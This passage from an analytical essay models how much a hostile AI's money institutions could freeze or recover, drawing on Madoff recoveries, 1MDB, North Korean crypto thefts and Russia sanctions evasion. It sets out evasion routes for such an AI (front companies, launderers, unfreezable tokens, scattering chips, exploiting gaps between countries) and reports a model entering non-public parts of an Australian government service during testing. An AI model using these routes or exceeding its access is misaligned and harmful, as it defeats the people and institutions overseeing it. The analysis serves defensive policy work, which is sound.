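These limits would protect only a minority of an AI's spending. With a 12-month median delay and a constant recognition rate, a payment made before recognition has a one in four chance of being more than two years old when recognition comes. So about a quarter of the converted money would fall outside the federal limit, however fast the AI spent it, and less than 2% would fall outside a six-year limit. This assumes that somebody files for bankruptcy immediately after recognition. The good-faith defence would protect far more, since most of the AI's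 suppliers would have given fair value without knowing that anything was wrong.

A front company that pays its bills may also never go bankrupt. The authorities would then need a way to reach its property that doesn't depend on unpaid debts.

### Taking what the money bought

Forfeiture depends on a crime. Congress wrote the main American rules on criminal forfeiture for drug offences, so they are in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, but other federal forfeiture laws borrow their procedures. A convicted person loses the proceeds of the crime and any of their property that they used, or meant to use, to commit it. Property includes land, goods, and intangible things such as rights, claims and securities, which covers nearly everything an AI might buy that a person or company can own.

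Criminal confiscation requires a conviction. Since an AI can't be guilty of an offence, prosecutors would have to convict a human accomplice, or perhaps the front company. Civil forfeiture, which the United States used in the 1MDB case, needs no conviction, but the property must still be linked to a crime.

If there was a crime, moving the property afterwards gives limited protection. *Liability of the United States for State and Local Taxes*, a legal opinion written for the Justice Department, explains that under a doctrine called relation back, a court's forfeiture order gives the state title from the date of the offence. Suppose the AI uses its chips to commit a crime in January and moves them to a second front company in March, and a court orders forfeiture the following year. The law then treats the government as having owned the chips since January. The second company can keep them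 only if it is a good-faith purchaser, meaning it paid for them and had no reasonable cause to suspect they were subject to forfeiture.

American courts have disagreed about whether people who paid nothing can keep what they received. In *92 Buena Vista* (1993), the government traced the money used to buy a woman's house to drug dealing, and she said she hadn't known where it came from. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the "innocent owner" defence was not limited to buyers and earlier owners. Congress tightened the rules in 2000. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. James Munson* (2012), the trial court had rejected a claim from someone who was given a share of a house after the giver's arrest. She hadn't bought it, and she had reason to suspect that the government could take it.

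An AI under suspicion would therefore gain little by giving its property to friends. It could sell the property to an honest buyer, who would probably get to keep it. But the AI would then hold money again, which institutions could freeze.

### How EU law differs

The EU adopted a directive on confiscation in 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 23 November 2026, according to eucrim's *New Directive on Asset Recovery and Confiscation*. Under the text on EUR-Lex, courts normally confiscate property after a final conviction. If they can't take the original property, they can take other property of equal value. For example, if an AI had hidden its chips, a court could take a house from its convicted accomplice instead.

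The directive protects good-faith third parties much as American law does. A third party loses the property if they knew, or should have known, that the transfer was meant to avoid confiscation. A court can infer this if the price was far below market value, or if the accused still controls the property after giving it to someone close to them.

The bigger difference is in cases without a conviction. The directive requires states to allow confiscation when a defendant falls ill, flees or dies, or when certain time limits expire, but only if the case could otherwise have ended in a conviction, which a case against an AI could not. Another article covers unexplained wealth when a court is satisfied that the property came from the activities of a criminal organisation. The court can consider whether the property has a plausible lawful source, and a front company with real customers would provide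 one. Member states can go further, but the directive itself would be of limited use without a human to charge.

### Why so much of Madoff's money came back

The largest recovery from a Ponzi scheme followed the collapse of Bernard Madoff's firm in December 2008. Irving Picard, the lawyer a court appointed to wind up the firm, puts customers' losses at about $20 billion in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*. He had recovered nearly $10.5 billion within six years, according to International Business Times' *Bernie Madoff Victims' Recovery Rises to Nearly $10.5bn*. By 21 August 2026, more than 17 years after the collapse, he had recovered or reached agreements to recover about $15.485 billion, roughly three quarters of the loss, according to the Madoff Trustee's website (2026).

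The percentage depends on how one measures the loss. In 2014, Picard, the Madoff trustee, estimated that customers had lost $17.5 billion in principal. By March 2026 he had accepted claims worth $20.3 billion, according to his *Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (2026). The recoveries themselves probably caused part of the increase, because an investor who returns money can often claim some of it back alongside the other victims. One fund, Maxam, repaid $97.8 million, which increased its claim by about $61 million.

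The US Justice Department ran a separate fund that distributed forfeited assets, including to people who had invested with Madoff indirectly. It paid out over $4.3 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Madoff Victim Fund Makes Final Distribution, With 94% of Fraud Losses Recovered*. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the fund's claimants, in 127 countries, would recover an average of 93.71% of their proven losses.

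The table shows some of the trustee's settlements. Feeder funds collected money from their own clients and invested it with Madoff.

| Who paid | Connection to Madoff | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Estate of Jeffry Picower | Investor | $5 billion |
| Tremont Group | Feeder funds | $1.025 billion |
| Kingate funds | Feeder funds | $860 million |
| Thema International | Feeder fund | $687 million |
| Carl Shapiro and related parties | Investors | $550 million |
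| JPMorgan Chase | Madoff's bank | $543 million |
| US tax authority (IRS) | Received tax on dividends that never existed | $326 million |
| Hadassah | Charity that had invested | $45 million |

The first three settlements account for about 44% of what the trustee recovered. Picower's estate forfeited about $2.2 billion more to the government.

So much came back mainly because most of the money had gone to other investors. Suppose Cole deposited $1 million with Madoff and withdrew $1.5 million, while Dunn deposited $1 million and withdrew nothing. Cole's $500,000 profit came from other customers' deposits. Cole may have been honest, but he gave nothing in return for that $500,000, so the good-faith defence covers only his original $1 million. If he withdrew the profit recently enough, he has to return it, and the trustee can use it to repay people like Dunn.

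Investors like Cole were also easy to find because Madoff's records listed their accounts. Many were banks, funds or wealthy families with assets that a court could reach. Even so, some cases took a long time. In 2022, a judge ordered a group of investors including Sage Associates and Sage Realty to return $16.88 million. Their appeals ended only in June 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. By then the trustee had also sued several people who had received money from the two firms.

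The work cost about $2.8 billion, or 18 cents for every dollar recovered. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers of failed brokers, paid for it, so the cost didn't come out of the victims' recoveries. According to SIPC (2026), customers had received nearly $15.4 billion by February 2026, including about $851 million that SIPC had advanced.

An AI that bought chips at the market price would leave no investors like Cole. Its suppliers would have given full value for the money, so even a trustee as persistent as Picard might recover almost nothing from them. The Madoff case is a much better guide to an AI that ran its own Ponzi scheme or gave large sums to its allies.

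### How much comes back in other cases

Most victims of fraud do much worse than Madoff's. In ACFE's 2026 survey, 56% of organisations recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of their loss, and 15% recovered all of it. If the partial recoveries averaged half the loss, which is only a guess, the average organisation recovered about 30% of its loss.

Part of the reason may be that few organisations try very hard. Only a quarter sued the fraudster, although 82% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement or a judgment for the victim. Organisations probably sue when they expect to win and think the fraudster can pay, so suing in every case would succeed less often. A state facing a hostile AI would have much stronger reasons to try than a typical company in the survey.

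The figures for organised crime are lower still. Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016) estimated that authorities in the EU provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014, and finally confiscated 1.1%. Europol later calculated that seizures amounted to between 2.2% and 4.4% of the revenue from nine criminal markets, according to Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*. The range is wide because estimates of that revenue run from €92 billion to €188 billion a year. In January 2026, EU justice ministers were still trying to raise a confiscation rate of under 2%, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*.

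These percentages are too low to use directly for *c* because they include the proceeds of undetected crimes, whereas *c* measures what institutions recover after recognising the AI. It may be more relevant that final confiscations in Europol's first estimate were half as large as provisional seizures. But cases take years, so the two figures don't describe the same property.

The 1MDB case may be the closest comparison, because the thieves bought valuable things that the authorities could look for. The United States recovered or helped recover about 31% of the stolen money.

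The table puts these rates into the earlier model, with 90% of the unspent money frozen and a 12-month median delay.

| Source of the recovery rate | *c* | Share kept, 3-month spender | Share kept, 24-month spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | 76% | 22% | 16% |
| 1MDB | 31% | 60% | 35% |
| ACFE survey, assuming half in partial cases | 30% | 61% | 35% |
| Worked example | 10% | 78% | 44% |
| EU confiscation rate | 2% | 85% | 47% |

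All these rates measure money that was eventually recovered, which matters more to victims than to an AI. If the authorities seize a chip after three years, they may get back a fair part of its price at auction, but the AI will already have computed with it for three years. Recovery weakens a hostile AI only if it happens before the AI has got what it needs from the purchase.

### Which purchases would an AI keep?

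The possible purchases below run roughly from the easiest to recover to the hardest.

| Purchase | Can the authorities seize it? | Can anyone cancel it? | What the AI probably keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits and shares | Yes | Yes, banks and brokers can refuse instructions | The results of votes already cast |
| Buildings and chips | Yes, if they can find them | No, but suppliers can cut off the electricity | Whatever it has already computed |
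| Rented computing | No, because it belongs to the provider | Yes, the provider can end the contract | Whatever it has already computed |
| Wages and political influence | Rarely wages, sometimes donations | Only future payments | Finished work and political decisions |
| Research results and copied data | Patents, and any copies they find | No | Nearly everything |

An AI that deposits its money or buys shares has only exchanged one claim for another, and American forfeiture law explicitly covers claims and securities. The AI can still use shares to do lasting harm before anyone seizes them, for instance by voting for directors who sell a factory.

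A building can't move, and its owner usually appears in a land register, but chips are harder to find. The EU directive gives national asset recovery offices direct access to registers of land, vehicles, aircraft, boats, companies and bank accounts, but it lists no register of computer chips. An AI could ship chips abroad, or split them between many sites to attract less attention than one large warehouse would.

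**Rented computing.** The provider can switch the AI off within minutes of recognising it, without waiting for a court to rule on ownership. The authorities might also take any unused credit, since American forfeiture law covers contractual rights. So an AI that has prepaid for a year of computing could lose most of that money if it is recognised in the first month. Money it has already spent on finished calculations cannot be recovered.

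**Wages and political influence.** An engineer who did honest work for fair pay can normally keep the money, and nobody can undo the work. Donations are easier to claw back because the recipient gave little or nothing in return. The bankruptcy code partly protects gifts to charities, but only those made by natural persons, so a front company's gifts wouldn't qualify. Even if a trustee recovered every donation to a politician, any law the politician had helped pass would stay in force until someone repealed it.

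**Research results and copied data.** The state can take a patent or seize a server, but neither helps much if the AI has kept a copy of the information elsewhere. A court can forbid people to use a stolen design, but a hostile AI would ignore the order. The objection is strongest here because the AI might keep the full value of what it bought.

The value of *c* therefore depends heavily on what the AI buys. Suppose institutions recover half of what it spends on buildings and chips, soon enough to matter, but none of what it spends on research. A 3-month spender would keep 44% of its wealth if it bought only buildings and chips, and 87% if it bought only research. For a 24-month spender, the figures are 27% and 48%.

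Even so, the AI would need computers to use its research, and institutions can seize those or switch them off. What the AI buys before institutions recognize it as hostile keeps its full value only if the AI can copy it or has already used it. The AI can keep using the copies only if some of its hardware escapes seizure.

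## How does North Korea still spend what it steals?

The argument that money is only a claim should hold up much better against North Korea than against a fraudster who stays hidden for years. Since 2006, UN Security Council resolutions have required every member state to freeze the assets of the North Korean bodies behind the country's nuclear and missile programmes. A bank that follows these rules doesn't have to work out whether a North Korean arms dealer is an enemy, so there is effectively no delay in recognising one.

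If institutions froze 90% of the money without delay, as in the worked example, North Korea would keep a tenth of what it steals. It seems to keep far more, mainly because it now steals crypto tokens.

### How much North Korea steals

A UN Panel of Experts monitored the sanctions until April 2024, when it disbanded after Russia vetoed its renewal. In its last report, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on crypto companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its report, *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), gives official theft totals for 2024 and most of 2025. The 2024 total includes only thefts that member governments could attribute to North Korea with high certainty,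 so the true figure may be higher.

The table also includes a US State Department figure from Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The 2026 figures are a blockchain-analysis firm's estimates, reported in TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* and, for the first half of the year, in RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*.

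| Period | Amount stolen | Source | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2023 | about $3 billion | UN Panel of Experts | Official, suspected attacks |
| 2024 | at least $1.19 billion | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | Official |
| January–September 2025 | at least $1.65 billion | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | Official |
| All of 2025 | more than $2 billion | US State Department | Official |
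| January–June 2026 | $643 million | RYT9, citing TRM Labs | Private estimate |
| January–October 2026 | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs | Private estimate |

Two thefts dominate the recent figures. The exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025, a loss the Monitoring Team values at $1.4 billion. In October 2026, Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, lost about $6.36 billion, roughly half of everything TRM Labs thinks North Korea has stolen since 2017. Without Binance, the estimate for 2026 would be about $1 billion, including $351.6 million taken from the exchange Bitget in September. *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Bitget's head blamed North Korea.

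Private estimates of how much North Korea has stolen differ. TRM Labs' figures imply a total of about $5.4 billion by the end of 2025. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) reports that Chainalysis put the total at $6.75 billion or more. The official figures add up to about $6.2 billion, but this includes attacks that the UN panel only suspected North Korea of carrying out.

### What institutions froze

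By the time the FBI named North Korea as the Bybit thief, five days after the theft, the tokens were already moving. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, reported that the thieves had turned 83% of the stolen ether into bitcoin within 11 days. Two months after the theft, Zhou said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money and had lost track of about 28%. Tracing a token doesn't stop its holder from using it, and by Zhou's count only 3.8% of the money, about $55 million, was frozen.

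Institutions did much better after the Binance theft. According to TRM Labs, most of the money left the exchange in about 20 minutes. A Secret Service official quoted in the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) says investigators identified and froze stolen funds within minutes of the hack. By 23 November, the United States had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, or about 46% of the total. Earlier that month, a Justice Department official had slightly overstated the share by speaking of halting "about half of this historic breach" (Justice Department, 2026).

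These first freezes came before any official accusation. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reported that the FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October, two days after the theft. The FBI also asked crypto companies to block a list of addresses. The theft was obvious, so token issuers could act without knowing who the thief was. An AI that stole tokens would face the same immediate response even if nobody suspected an AI, but one that earned its tokens honestly would not.

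The rise from 4% to 46% probably reflects what the thieves took more than better enforcement. Nearly all of Bybit's loss was in ether and closely related tokens, and nobody issues ether or can cancel it. Binance also lost a lot of stablecoins, whose issuers can freeze them. White reports that about $2.4 billion of the money frozen at first was in two stablecoins, and expects Binance to get nearly all of that back. Another $600 million or so might stay locked where neither the thieves nor Binance can reach it, which would keep it from North Korea just as well as returning it to Binance would.

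The thieves seem to have had trouble disposing of the rest. They spent the first few days swapping tokens in thousands of apparently automated transactions, according to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). On 30 October, TRM Labs estimated that they still held $2.4 billion in tokens that no issuer could freeze. More than three weeks later, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) put the amount in wallets linked to the attack at $2.35 billion. The two estimates may not count the same wallets, and Radar Digital is not a very strong source. But if both are roughly right, the thieves had got rid of very little of these holdings after three weeks, even though they could swap billions between tokens in days.

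### How tokens become goods

Exchanging ether for bitcoin isn't conversion in the sense used here, because North Korea still has to find someone who will give it something for the bitcoin. Official reports describe this process in outline:

1. **Intermediaries take the tokens.** Michael Barnhart, a researcher who has tracked North Korean cybercrime for years, says that the group behind the Bybit and Binance thefts usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reported this.
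2. **Brokers abroad provide ordinary money.** The Monitoring Team found that North Korea relied heavily on private traders in China for this step. It also used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or from North Korean IT workers. Other helpers were in Russia, Cambodia, Vietnam, Argentina and the United Arab Emirates.
3. **Front companies buy goods.** State bodies under UN sanctions use companies abroad that hide the connection to North Korea.

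The Monitoring Team found that North Korean officials sometimes used stablecoins directly in deals involving military equipment and copper, a raw material for munitions. One state arms dealer that uses cryptocurrency in its trade has been on the UN's sanctions list for years. To stop such a payment, the stablecoin's issuer would first have to link an address to North Korea.

A lump-sum sale also shifts the risk of a freeze to the launderer. If the tokens are frozen after the launderer has paid for them, North Korea keeps the money. The freeze can still hurt North Korea later, because launderers who expect freezes will offer less for the next batch.

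The two-rate model leaves out this cost. It counts unfrozen money at full value, but an isolated owner has to sell it at a discount. If intermediaries keep a share *d*, the owner ends up with (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*) of what it started with. With an invented discount of 20%, North Korea would end up with about 77% of the Bybit money and 43% of the Binance money. Intermediaries would have to keep about 90% of the unfrozen Bybit money, or 82% of the unfrozen Binance money, to leave North Korea with only 10% of what it stole in either case, as a near-complete freeze would. Discounts that large seem unlikely when several launderers are competing.

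North Korea has found money in the banking system harder to steal than cryptocurrency. In 2016 its hackers sent instructions to transfer nearly $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. They got away with $81 million, because banks stopped almost all the other payments. Luck helped, as a spelling mistake in one instruction made a bank suspicious. The Monitoring Team says that North Korea formed a specialised team to steal cryptocurrency around that time, after other units had some success against banks. These results fit the argument that money is only a claim quite well, because North Korea kept the least when it needed the most banks to cooperate, though crypto exchanges may simply have been easier to break into.

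### What the money is worth to North Korea

The thefts are large compared with North Korea's economy. Lee (2026) reports in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* that the Binance theft was equivalent to 22% of the country's 2025 gross domestic product. This implies an economy of about $29 billion, so the $2 billion stolen in 2025 would be about 7% of output. These comparisons are rough because outsiders have to estimate North Korea's output and thieves have to sell stolen tokens below market price.

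Trade may be a better comparison, since North Korea needs foreign money mainly for imports. South Korea's trade agency, KOTRA, put the North's recorded exports in 2024 at about $360 million. The official theft figure for that year is more than three times as large. Even after a heavy discount, stolen tokens probably brought in more foreign money than all recorded exports.

The Monitoring Team lists procurement and the nuclear and ballistic missile programmes among the uses of the stolen money. In 2023, US officials claimed that cybercrime funded about half of the missile programme, as White notes. That figure is hard to check because nobody outside the North Korean government knows the programme's budget. Even if it is right, North Korea might have kept the missiles without the thefts and cut something else.

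North Korea has other income. Lee reports that it has earned an estimated $22 billion in foreign income since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, or over $4 billion a year. That annual amount is at least twice what official figures suggest it stole in either 2024 or 2025. The country also sends workers abroad, although a UN resolution required member states to send them home by December 2019. The Monitoring Team counted 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers in China and found IT delegations in at least seven other countries.

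The missiles show that an owner under some of the strictest sanctions in the world can still get foreign money and buy foreign goods with it, though they don't prove that stolen tokens are enough to sustain a weapons programme. Isolation has still cost North Korea a lot. An ordinary country could have bought copper through a bank at the market price, without paying a launderer or risking having its funds frozen.

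### How far the comparison holds for an AI

North Korea's most important advantage may be that it can keep what it buys, which a hostile AI probably couldn't. Once copper or machine parts reach its territory, foreign police can't seize them, so the recovered share, *c*, is close to zero. It also has an army and nuclear weapons to deter anyone who might try. An AI's chips would normally be within reach of some country's police. North Korea also has neighbours willing to overlook much of its business, whereas an AI might not find a state to shelter it.

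North Korea has also had a long time to build its channels. Its state trading companies and their foreign fronts were evading sanctions well before the first big crypto thefts, and it can post its own citizens abroad to deal with brokers. A newly exposed AI would have to find intermediaries while people were searching for it, unless it had found them beforehand. An AI that expected its funds to be frozen would have good reason to prepare early.

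It is harder to say whether launderers would deal with a hostile AI. They may be willing to work with North Korea partly because it doesn't threaten them personally. An AI trying to take control from everyone would threaten them too, so some might refuse. Others might reason that a single deal makes no difference to the outcome, or might never find out who the customer is, since an AI could pose as an ordinary criminal or even as North Korea.

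An AI might also need less from the outside world in some respects. North Korea has to get bulky goods past sanctions, while an AI might mostly want computing power, which it can use from anywhere. But only a few companies sell computing power in bulk, and they have much more to lose than a copper trader does.

Delay probably matters more to an AI than to North Korea, whose government can wait years to spend stolen money. The AI in the opening example had $2 billion in tokens. Suppose institutions recognised the AI immediately and froze 46% of its tokens, as they did with the Binance money, and intermediaries kept 20% of the rest. The AI would eventually have about $870 million to spend. If that money took an average of 12 months to spend, the AI would have spent only about $340 million within six months, when it needed its purchases.

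But an AI that planned ahead could hold all its tokens in bitcoin. The Bybit figure of about 4% frozen would then be a better guide, and the same AI could eventually spend about $1.5 billion, including $600 million by the deadline. It would still have to find people willing to sell it what it needed.

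## What if only some countries act?

North Korea can spend stolen tokens partly because people in other countries still deal with it. The two-rate model leaves out such gaps because it treats recognition as a single event that reaches every institution at once. Each government would have to decide for itself that an AI is hostile. A London bank could cut off a front company on Monday, and the company could still be a customer in Dubai on Friday.

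### Why governments would disagree

Governments would start with different evidence. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The fullest account of what the model had done was presumably in OpenAI's logs, so if the model had been hostile, Australian investigators would have needed an American company's help to find out.

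Rival governments would also find it harder to rule out a human culprit. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that a runaway American AI is moving money through Chinese banks. Chinese officials would have to consider whether an American agency was moving the money and blaming an AI. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

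Even governments that agreed on the facts might have different powers. The main American sanctions law might not cover an AI built in California, even though every other country would see it as a foreign threat. Some governments would also have more to lose by acting. A country that gets jobs and taxes from the AI's data centre has a reason to ask for more proof.

### The cost of missing countries and bad timing

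Suppose 60% of the AI's unspent money is in countries that act. The frozen share *f* is then at most 0.6. If those countries freeze 90% of the money they can reach, as in the worked example, *f* is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

It falls further if they act at different times. Suppose countries with 30% of the money act first and countries with another 30% act a week later. The AI learns of the first freeze and can use the week to move money out of the second group. The table uses the same 12-month median delay and 10% recovery rate, and leaves out anything the AI converts during that week.

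| What the countries do | Frozen share | Kept by 3-month spender | Kept by 24-month spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| All act together | 90% | 78% | 44% |
| Countries with 60% of the money act together | 54% | 84% | 64% |
| Half of that 60% is frozen late, and half of the late part has moved | 40.5% | 85% | 72% |
| Half of that 60% is frozen late, and all of the late part has moved | 27% | 87% | 80% |

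For the 24-month spender, bad timing can help almost as much as having 40% of the money in countries that never act. So the first group might do better to wait. If waiting a month brought in the second group, the 24-month spender would keep about 65% of its wealth instead of 80%, and the 3-month spender would keep 85% instead of 87%. This assumes that the AI doesn't hear about the plan, but it becomes more likely to hear with every government that joins.

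An AI could also move its money before anyone acts, but it would have to guess which countries would not take part. Switzerland, long known for neutrality and bank secrecy, joined the sanctions on Russia in 2022.

### Asking another country for help

A government that has recognised the AI usually can't order a foreign bank to freeze an account. Its prosecutors have to ask the other country for mutual legal assistance. Officials there check the request against local law and, if necessary, ask a local court for an order. Many countries also require that the conduct would be a crime under their own law, which is a problem if the only culprit is an AI.

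There are few official figures on how long this takes. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), a report by President Obama's review group on US surveillance, found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for online records. In that time, a 3-month spender would convert 96% of its remaining money and a 24-month spender 34%. The figure is old, and because it covers requests for evidence, an urgent request for a freeze would probably go faster.

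Most EU countries enforce each other's freezing orders much faster. Under a 2018 EU regulation, a country that receives an urgent freezing order from another member has 48 hours to decide whether to recognise it and another 48 hours to carry it out. In those four days, the 3-month spender would spend only about 4% of its remaining money. Interpol's system for stopping payments has also worked within two days. The long delays are therefore avoidable, but mostly between countries that agreed in advance to trust each other's orders.

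### How goods kept reaching Russia

Some countries may not act even when the evidence is clear. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and others restricted exports to Russia, but China and Turkey, two of its main trading partners, did not. Both knew about the invasion, so better evidence would not have persuaded them to join.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) examines how European goods reached Russia despite sanctions. EU and British exports to Russia more than halved, while their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply. These three countries are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks.

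More trade with Armenia might just mean that Armenians were buying more. To test this, the three economists compared exports of sanctioned goods and other goods, before and after the sanctions, to these countries and to the rest of the world. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries grew by an extra 20–45% relative to other goods. The two kinds of goods had followed similar trends before March 2022, which makes it more likely that the sanctions caused the difference.

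Many of the goods never arrived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Austria records €100,000 of machine exports to Armenia, but Armenia records only €40,000 of machine imports from Austria. The other €60,000 of machines probably stayed in Russia on the way. Such missing trade made up about half of the abnormal exports to the three countries in 2022–23.

New routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. A delay that long would still be serious for an AI that needed its purchases within six months, unless it had set up its routes in advance.

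*The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a later version of the study, found that the detour offset less than 10% of the sanctions' overall impact on Russia, but more than 50% for many individual products. The products that got through cost substantially more. An AI might need only a few products, above all chips, which are small and valuable enough to be worth a detour. The average for all goods may therefore make sanctions look more effective than they would be against an AI.

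Direct trade with countries that had not joined the sanctions did more to fill the gap. Chinese and Turkish exports to Russia rose above their earlier trend from about mid-summer 2022, especially in sanctioned goods. The Institute of International Finance, a banking industry group, found that Turkey, China and India increased exports to both Russia and Central Asia, according to bne IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom*.

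### Who breaks sanctions, and why

Russia's case fits a wider pattern that the political scientist Bryan Early describes in *Busted Sanctions* (2015). Early distinguishes between companies that trade with a sanctioned country for profit, as traders in the United Arab Emirates did with Iran, and governments that support it at their own expense for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. Companies from US allies were often among those trading for profit, so a friendly government's promise to help doesn't guarantee that its companies will.

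A hostile AI would probably depend mostly on people who wanted a profit, as North Korea does. A government might also protect the AI if it thought the AI would be useful against a rival. But a hostile AI might threaten every government, whereas Russia did not threaten to take control of China or Turkey. Once governments believed the AI threatened them, they would have much stronger reasons to join a freeze than they had in 2022.

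Other research on evasion is less clear-cut. Chupilkin and colleagues cite a study of small-arms embargoes that found no unusual trade among the targets' neighbours, and two other studies that found no evidence of evasion through diverted trade.

### What secondary sanctions changed

Governments can also put pressure on countries that stay out. Secondary sanctions penalise outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned party, even if their own country allows it. On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed an order under which foreign banks that support Russia's defence industry can lose their correspondent accounts, the accounts they hold with American banks to make dollar payments (National Law Review, *New Russia Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Banks Worldwide*, 2023). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warned that anyone supporting Russia's war effort risked losing access to the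 American financial system (Tandon, *U.S. Starts Targeting Banks That Help Russian War in Ukraine*, 2023).

The threat seems to have worked on many banks. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia began delaying or refusing payments related to Russia. The banks did this while their governments' policies stayed the same.

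In the trade data, Chupilkin and colleagues also found much less rerouting of products whose sellers usually rely on banks to finance or guarantee the sale. This supports the money-as-claim argument, because it suggests that trade was harder to reroute when it needed a bank's cooperation.

The pressure didn't close every route. bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* describes a finding that exports of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia still increased in 2025. The pressure also came late, since the order followed the invasion by 22 months. In that time, a 24-month spender would convert 60% of its remaining money and a 3-month spender practically all of it. Governments could act sooner against an AI because they now have the Russian order as a model, but they would still need to tell foreign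 banks which customers to refuse.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have begun to discuss how to warn each other about AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

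China's official summary, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), devotes three sentences to the AI agreement, none of which mention evidence, accounts or assets. The White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is almost identical, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese summary also reports that police from the two countries jointly solved several drug cases and caught dozens of suspects. The two countries can evidently work together on investigations when they choose to, but the AI agreement includes no similar commitment.

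By mid-November, public documents still didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents counted, or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes. Bessent said in an interview that the talks did include uncontrolled AI agents, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. He runs the Treasury, which administers American sanctions, so a Chinese warning that reached it would reach people who know how to freeze assets.

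When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement would not help anyone stop a payment. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

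A warning alone could still be valuable. Suppose China would take six months to recognise the AI without help, but one month after an American warning. With the warning, a 24-month spender would convert 4% of its remaining money before China recognised it, instead of 22%, and a 3-month spender would convert 28% instead of 86%. The warning would have to stay secret, or the AI could move its money before either country acted.

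### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, signed by leaders on 9 November 2026, covers information sharing in more detail. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries that day. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies on the Dutch list include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google, Meta and Amazon are not on it.

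The signers commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details are much weaker. The signers only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including failures to control an AI, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. No signer has to hand over particular evidence or freeze anything. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth, which seems fair as far as money is concerned.

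Developers also promise to be able to shut down models "within their control". This could stop a hostile AI on its developer's own machines before it had spent much, but it would not stop a copy running on computers that a front company had rented in another country.

### How far a small coalition could reach

A few countries could still do a lot of damage to an AI's finances, because spending money held in one country often depends on institutions in another. Suppose an AI's front company has $500 million in a bank in a country that hasn't acted, and wants to pay a chip seller elsewhere in dollars. Its bank would normally send the payment through a correspondent account at a bank in the United States, which can block it. The AI would still have its balance, but couldn't use it for this purchase.

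It could ask the seller to accept another currency. In earlier research, Chupilkin and colleagues found that trade under sanctions had shifted from the dollar towards the Chinese yuan. Each use of the dollar as a weapon gives other countries another reason to prepare alternatives, so this weapon may become less effective over time.

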